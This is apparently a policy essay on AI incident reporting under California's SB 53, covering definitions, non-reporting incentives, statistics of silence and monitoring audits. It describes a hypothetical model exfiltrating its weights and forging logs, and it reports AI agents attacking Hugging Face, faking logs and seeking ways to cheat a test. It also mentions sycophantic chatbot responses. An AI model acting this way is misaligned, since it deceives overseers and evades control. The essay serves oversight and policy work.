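Even when staff detect an event, the law may not require them to report it. Sidhu and colleagues found wide differences among the main definitions of an AI incident, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

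| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports | No | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment |
| OECD | Yes | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights |
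| California, "critical safety incident" | In three of the four categories | Stolen or altered weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and one kind of deception by a model |

New York and Illinois use California's definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Two hypothetical events show how much that definition leaves out.

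Suppose an unreleased model doing routine coding work for its developer copies its own weights to an outside server and forges the logs to hide this. Staff find the copy before it does any damage. The developer would almost certainly have to report this, because the model used deception to evade monitoring when it was not being tested, and a copy beyond the developer's control plausibly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

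Now suppose criminals steal the same model's weights from the developer. They can remove the model's safeguards and use it however they like, but they are not known to have hurt anyone yet. The developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, because stolen weights count only if someone dies or is injured. Yet the theft may well be the more dangerous event, since the thieves probably intend to misuse the model.

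The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the deception category is to apply. Nobody was injured, so OpenAI had to report it only if the attack met every condition in that category. Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions that July.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to complete their task. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test. The test measured hacking ability, so the attack arguably counted as "outside" a test meant to provoke deception. The hardest condition to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk". The attack did limited damage, far less than killing more than 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

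On 10 August a state official, Jonathan Snow, told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month METR and Redwood Research published their report on the attack. The faked logs are further evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI, but they don't settle whether the risk of a catastrophe had increased.

A developer therefore has to work out how dangerous an incident was before it knows whether reporting is required. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to provide that information. A doctor can report a case of liver failure without showing that the drug threatens thousands of people.

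SB 53 defines incidents too narrowly to give the state much warning. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's, and none of them triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. There is a case for a narrow definition, because an office that receives too many trivial reports may overlook a serious one.

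### Why a company might not file

A company that recognises a reportable incident may still prefer not to put it in writing. Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from keeping records of harm. He points out that engineers need a frank account of what went wrong to fix it, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want the same account. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead record user complaints and bugs, without calling them incidents or harms.

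US drug rules reduce this fear by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but has no similar provision on admissions.

OpenAI's experience may make other companies more cautious about disclosing incidents. It published an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and less than four months later California's attorney general sued it over its lack of safeguards, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. However, OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent, because Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days earlier. In an earlier incident, AI agents hijacked a German website in May, but this became public only when Reuters linked it to OpenAI in September.

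The penalty for not filing is also limited. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the section on fines in the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, applies only to large frontier developers.

Employees can sometimes report what their company does not, but SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the servers may not qualify, even though they could easily be the first to notice that a model has copied itself.

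California's general whistleblower law protects employees who don't qualify under SB 53 when they report legal violations. But a company breaks no reporting rule by not disclosing an incident that falls outside the definition, so there may be no violation to report. Employees who do qualify under SB 53 have fairly strong protection. If one of them shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

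Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through the same state portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but is not required to review the public's. Its annual report leaves out incidents it has not reviewed, so the totals will omit any report from the public that goes unreviewed.

The form must also have a space to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The victim of an attack by an AI agent could describe the damage, but would rarely know whether the agent had deceived its developer or was being tested.

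Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### How much silence proves

If California's first annual report lists no incidents, that could mean that none occurred or that nobody reported the ones that did. A simple calculation shows how much the reporting fraction matters.

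Let *p* be the chance that one use of a model causes harm, and suppose that people use the model *n* times. If somebody reports every harm, the chance of receiving no reports is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If the rate of harm were any higher, there would probably have been at least one report, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

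*p* ≤ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If only a fraction *r* of harms reach the regulator, then each use has a chance *rp* of producing a report, and the bound becomes:

*p* ≤ 3/(*rn*)

Here is what a regulator could conclude after a million uses without a single report.

| Reporting fraction | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Harms that could have occurred at that rate |
|---|---|---|
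| 100% | 1 in 333,000 | 3 |
| 16% | 1 in 53,000 | 19 |
| 6% | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |

The 6% comes from the drug studies and the 16% from the invented example above. Nobody knows the right figure for AI.

The calculation assumes that the regulator knows both *n* and *r*, that every use carries the same risk, and that one failure does not make another more likely. These assumptions often fail for AI. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much they use their models, and if nobody checks the logs, *r* could be close to zero, so a lack of reports would be almost no evidence of safety. If a developer changes a model or its safeguards, a million safe uses before the change are a poor guide to the next million. Copies of the same model also share the same flaws. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together, so they cannot be treated as 700 independent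 trials.

The rule is especially unsuited to rare catastrophes. A disaster that killed hundreds of people would probably come to light without an incident report, so a lack of reports is good evidence that none has happened, but much weaker evidence that none will. Even with perfect reporting, it would take three billion uses without a disaster, under unchanged conditions, to show that the chance per use was below one in a billion. A model might pass that test and then cause a disaster when a skilled attacker got hold of it. Near misses and tests of a model's dangerous abilities can give some warning before the first disaster, which a count of past disasters cannot.

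### Gaps in the public record

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from databases built on news reports. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check one of these databases, because companies testing them on California's roads must report collisions within ten days and total mileage every year.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the companies' reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. Companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month and recorded none in more than half the months. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for delays in news coverage made little difference.

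Journalists have no reason to write about every minor collision, so one would expect the database to have fewer cases. The weak correlation is more worrying, because a rise in news reports may not reflect a rise in collisions.

The gap appears to be much larger for harm in private conversations. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about four million conversations with American users seeking support. The OECD's incident database had 77 matching entries for that year. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

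The four million is a rough estimate. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers assumed the same rate for other companies' chatbots. They also counted bad responses whether or not the user came to harm, while news reports mostly concern deaths, injuries and lawsuits. Dividing one figure by the other therefore wouldn't give the share of incidents that get reported, but the two figures do show that a news database can't be used to estimate how often chatbots respond badly.

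Developers published little about how they would report their own failures. Before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but found no information on any. The companies may still have had internal procedures, and OpenAI told the institute that it did. Anthropic and OpenAI also published regular reports on criminals and others who misused their models, which is easier for a company than publicising its own mistakes.

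Some system cards were late or missing in 2025. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety information by the time they release a new frontier model. Outsiders can't tell when an incident report is missing, as they can with a system card.

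### Reports from users

Users can detect problems that a developer missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that this worked because the problem was widespread and led to funny or alarming social media posts. A fault that affected only a few people or was dull to read about might not have attracted attention.

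They propose a more organised system, in which users would report problems with a particular AI system and someone would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. For example, a hospital might ask its staff to report mistakes by software that writes up doctors' notes, and discover that it often makes errors when patients have to take a medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the software company.

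This is similar to how drug regulators look for signals, and it would have some of the same weaknesses. Many people would not know they could report, and those who reported might blame the AI for something it had not caused. User reports also can't reveal much about a model that only its developer uses, at least until it attacks someone else.

### A duty to report near misses

A broader legal definition of an incident would help developers recognize what to report. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was harmed. They would also require reports of unexpected events, failed safeguards, and signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking. Under these rules, a developer would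 have to report the hypothetical theft, and OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

The main drawback is the number of reports. In the earlier example of a model that carried out 100,000 tasks, staff confirmed 12 attempts to get around a restriction. An office could easily read 12 short reports, but a developer with 100 times as many tasks might send 1,200 every three months. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine or anonymise some reports, or send a brief notice first and the details later. A regulator might accept a total for clumsy attempts and ask for individual reports only on the serious ones.

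They also warn that if companies have to report only what their risk assessments find, they have a reason to assess less. The law would therefore need to set minimum standards for the assessments.

The reports would also need more detail than SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the agents' test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before. A regulator would have wanted to know before July that OpenAI had observed irregular activity in May.

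McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents, because governments already have experience collecting reports on software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to resist. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary reports. Starting with security makes sense politically, but at first it would not help people whom a chatbot harms in private.

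California's law has no simple way to update its definition of a critical safety incident. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of an incident. In November 2026 the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

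### Usage figures

Harm can increase simply because more people use a product. The estimated number of conversations in which chatbots responded badly to users at risk of suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations with these users tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%.

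A newspaper could fairly report that the problem had grown by two-thirds, even though OpenAI could also fairly say that chatbots had become safer. A regulator needs both the total, to see how many people may need help, and the rate, to see whether the safeguards are improving. The data are so rough that the researchers' statistical model gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while the risk per conversation had fallen. AI companies could provide much better figures, as self-driving car companies already do when they report their mileage.

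### Searching for missed incidents

A regulator could get *n* from usage figures, but not *r*. To estimate *r*, someone has to look for incidents that the usual monitoring missed, as researchers did when they searched hospital records for unreported drug reactions.

In the example of 100,000 tasks, the monitoring software flagged 200 and staff confirmed 12 attempts to get around a restriction. Auditors could read a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,800 unflagged tasks. If they found one attempt, that would suggest about 100 among all the unflagged tasks, which would mean the software had caught only 12 of roughly 112. This estimate would be very uncertain because it depends on a single case. Even if the auditors found none, there could still be up to about 300 missed attempts by the rule of three, so they would need a larger sample to show that the software was working well.

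AI could do much of the reading, although a model might overlook the same things as the monitoring software, especially if both were versions of the same model. A developer can also stage incidents and count how many its monitors catch. This measures detection directly, but the result will be too high if the staged incidents are easier to spot than real ones.

AI developers are in a better position to do this than drug regulators. The FDA's Sentinel system must rely on records that doctors and insurers keep for other purposes, while a developer can choose what to record about its internal models. Developers know much less about what happens to users after a conversation ends. For private or widely spread harms, research on chatbots and self-harm recommends population surveys alongside company data.
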